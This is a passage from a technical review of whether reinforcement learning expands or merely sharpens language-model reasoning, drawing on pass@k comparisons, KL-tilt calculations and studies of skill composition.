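Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross in this way in math, code and visual reasoning. In math, they studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, a hard competition for US high school students, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

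Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, they found one for five of the six problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance.

Yue and colleagues also conclude that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models, but their evidence for this is weaker. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the responses the base model tends to write. But perplexity averages over tokens. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single step to which the base model assigns a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4%, so a response can have low perplexity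 and still contain a step that the base model would almost never take.

The gap at large $k$ remained even when the trained model's sampling temperature was raised to make its outputs as random as the base model's, so lost randomness explains only part of it. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting distribution. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed clearly above its base model at every $k$, which shows that pass@$k$ can detect expansion when it occurs.

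In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO, again without SFT, and drew 512 samples from each model on each of 120 AIME problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
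| Qwen3 8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

Training nearly doubled the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the advantage was gone by 256 attempts. In a hybrid like the one in *Sparse but Critical*, the trained 4B model supplied about 4% of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest. The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. The trained model may therefore have learned choices that help with more problems than its own pass@256 suggests, since its loss of variety lowers that score.

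Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a much smaller replication with Qwen3 14B. After 200 training steps, pass@1 had risen by 2.1 points while pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 means the model solved 19 problems instead of 20, which could easily be due to chance. More informatively, the trained model still solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed. Verma calls the result decisive for this setup, not a general law, and notes that much longer training with a wider range of tasks might change it.

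### Evidence for expansion

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports a different pattern in search agents, which answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. To make one agent, the developers trained GLM 4.5 Air, a released model that had already been post-trained, for three rounds on writing biomedical reports. They measured max@k, the best score among $k$ attempts, because a report can be partly right. On average, the trained agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen, and its max@k had risen at every $k$ tested.

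A second agent practiced finding a person or thing that fits several clues. The developers left out the training questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts, but the trained agent solved 37% of them at least once. Some of this would happen by chance. A model with a 3% success rate fails sixteen times in a row 61% of the time, and would then have a 39% chance of at least one success in sixteen new attempts, even without training. But chance alone wouldn't explain why the agent also improved so much on other questions, or why it could still solve, at least some of the time, every question the starting model always solved.

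Training can produce large gains of this kind on long tasks even if it only makes familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a search takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole search 0.5% of the time, and sixteen attempts succeed at least once in 8% of cases. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, a single attempt succeeds 61% of the time, and two attempts succeed at least once in 84% of cases, far more often than sixteen did before training. One of *KARL*'s experiments fits this explanation. The agents have to summarize their search history when it becomes too long, and letting the trained model write these summaries raised the untrained model's score from 0.44 to 0.54.

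According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its coding model's average score and its best score in several attempts also both rose throughout reinforcement learning. The clearest cases of sharpening involve models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, mostly on math. They don't show the limits of training for current frontier systems, which developers train for longer and on more varied tasks.

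The order of training stages may matter as well. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. Applying it directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When SFT on the same problems came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that a model refines solutions it has already seen but must explore if it hasn't seen them.

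SFT can't be the only cause of sharpening, because the math models Yue and colleagues studied had skipped it too. The number of attempts may explain part of the disagreement. The 4B model Zhang and colleagues trained was still almost 9 points ahead of its base model at 64 attempts and lost its lead only at 256. If they had stopped at 32, as Bansal and colleagues did, they would have called this expansion. The same doubt applies to *KARL*, which used 16 attempts. It doesn't affect the contrast Bansal and colleagues found between the two training orders, since they compared both at the same number of attempts.

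In their experiments, the gain from reinforcement learning also depended heavily on pretraining. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder, competition-style problems. A model four times as large scored higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in math and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger.

### Rewarding correctness or confidence

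"Sharpening" can also mean making a model favor the responses it already gives the highest probability, whether or not they are correct. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared this with rewarding correct answers, using the same reinforcement learning method for both. In the sharpening runs, the reward was the log probability that the original model gave to the response.

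With Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, sharpening reached 63.5% on a set of math problems early in training but fell to 19.6% by the end. Training with a reward for correctness ended at 66.9%. Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the sharpening objective favoring short answers, since each extra token can only lower a response's total log probability. When they trained on responses of a fixed length, sharpening was much more stable and ended at 60.0%. On harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, training with the reward for correctness gave the best results and also raised pass@k.

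Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening without training, by sampling from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power. This recovered 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on easier math problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME. Making the 4B base model start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain on AIME. Most of the remaining gain came from later choices that simple rules couldn't reproduce. For example, forcing the model to write "Wait" at set points cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

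These experiments are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning merely makes a model more confident, but not against the idea that it reweights responses by reward. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Making it more confident, for example by raising both probabilities to the fourth power and normalizing, makes the wrong answer 84% likely. Rewarding correctness instead makes the right answer more likely, and this is still a reweighting of the model's original responses.

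### When an answer counts as new

A base model gives almost every string some positive probability, so calling an answer "new" is useful only relative to a stated number of samples. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) calls a solution part of a model's "effective support" if the model produces it often enough to be found within a feasible budget. Sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If 256 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. If 1,024 attempts all fail, that limit drops to about 0.3%.

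Allowing many attempts can also make a base model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would answer about 23% of the problems correctly at least once in 256 tries per problem. Real models don't guess at random, but some of a base model's successes at large $k$ may still come from faulty reasoning, so researchers also read the solutions.

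Pass@k also can't settle whether training reweights. In the invented example, the expanded model is five times as likely as the base model to solve the hard problem, which is an ordinary change of probability. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove a stronger result. Suppose developers train for pass@k itself, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and the usual KL penalty. The ideal policy is again a tilted distribution, but with a different penalty coefficient for each prompt:

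$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x)=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}}$$

Here $p^*(x)$ is the ideal policy's success rate on prompt $x$. With $k=4$, the coefficient is 250 times $\beta$ for a problem that the ideal policy solves 90% of the time, and about a third of $\beta$ for one that it solves 10% of the time. The objective therefore puts less emphasis on easy problems and more on hard ones. Such training can expand the set of problems a model solves within a given number of samples, even though it only reweights the model's responses.

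### How a one-in-a-million response becomes common

Many small reweightings can add up to an enormous one. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the ideal tilt multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that developers repeat the process, using each trained policy as the reference model for the next round. After $n$ rounds,

$$\text{odds}_n=\text{odds}_0\times e^{\,n/\beta}$$

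At β = 1, each round multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A success rate of one in a million rises to 0.015% after 5 rounds, 2.2% after 10, 55% after 14 and 99.8% after 20. Fourteen rounds produce exactly the same result as a single tilt of the original model at β = 1/14.

This calculation assumes that each round reaches its ideal policy, but real training can reinforce only the responses it samples. With 1,000 samples in the first round, a one-in-a-million response has about a 0.1% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, every reward is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this lack of correct samples as the reason standard training stalls on the hardest problems, which are the ones that most require new reasoning.

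Rewarding partial progress can help training reach a response that the base model almost never gives. Suppose the response depends on three independent choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 1% of the time, so the probability of getting all three right is one in a million. Suppose also that the reward increases with each correct choice, in order, and that each round of training draws 1,000 samples.

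| Round | Samples with the next correct choice | Probability of that choice after the update | Probability of the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.0001% |
| 1 | About 10 have the first | 90% | 0.009% |
| 2 | About 9 have the first two | 90% | 0.8% |
| 3 | About 8 have all three | 90% | 73% |

Each round only makes some of the responses that the current policy has already produced more likely. After 3,000 samples in total, the most common response is one that the base model would produce about once in a million samples. If only the complete response had earned a reward, 3,000 samples would have had about a 0.3% chance of including it.

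Easier problems can replace partial credit if they reward the model for getting the first choice right, then the first two, and so on. A reward model trained on human preferences might also provide partial credit, but only if its scores rise as responses get closer to the rare one.

The final response in this example is new by any practical test of the base model, although the tilted distribution describes it perfectly well.

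### Combining known skills

The base model could make each of the three choices, and only the combination was rare. Qu describes a 2025 experiment on such combinations by Yuan and others. Models first learned simple functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately, without ever seeing one applied to the result of another, as in $f(g(x))$. With reinforcement learning, they then learned to combine the functions and could transfer this ability to new settings.

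It seems reasonable to call a combination of familiar parts new if the base model couldn't produce it within a realistic number of samples. Requiring every part to be new would exclude almost everything, since even an original program consists of operations the model can already perform. The sampling standard differs from task complexity, which measures the length of the shortest program that can bring out an ability, so an ability could be new by one standard but not the other.

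Being able to do each step of a task is often not enough for a model to learn the whole task. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, some checkpoints could carry out every step reliably but failed to improve with reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of steps, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. *OMEGA* (2025) had earlier found that models trained with reinforcement learning on two math skills separately rarely solved problems that required both, even when they did well on each alone. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills was insufficient, while training on combined tasks exposed the model to both the skills and how they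 interact.

Reinforcement learning works less well when the model lacks one of the skills it needs to combine. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed eight basic skills, a third of the total, from the training data. Reinforcement learning on the remaining skills did not recover them. Adding the missing skills back one at a time helped little with longer combinations, but adding examples that combined them with other skills restored much of the performance.

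Training can also teach a model when to use a method it already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. Each method suited one of two types of puzzle. They then used reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Models taught only one method leveled off at about 50–60% accuracy, while those taught both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method to use for which puzzle. This is reweighting that depends on the prompt, and the researchers saw no new method emerge.

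Most of these experiments used artificial tasks and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a failure to combine skills in them may not carry over to larger systems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with up to 30 billion parameters on problems built by combining existing ones. Pass@k rose at every model size, both in math and in other subjects.
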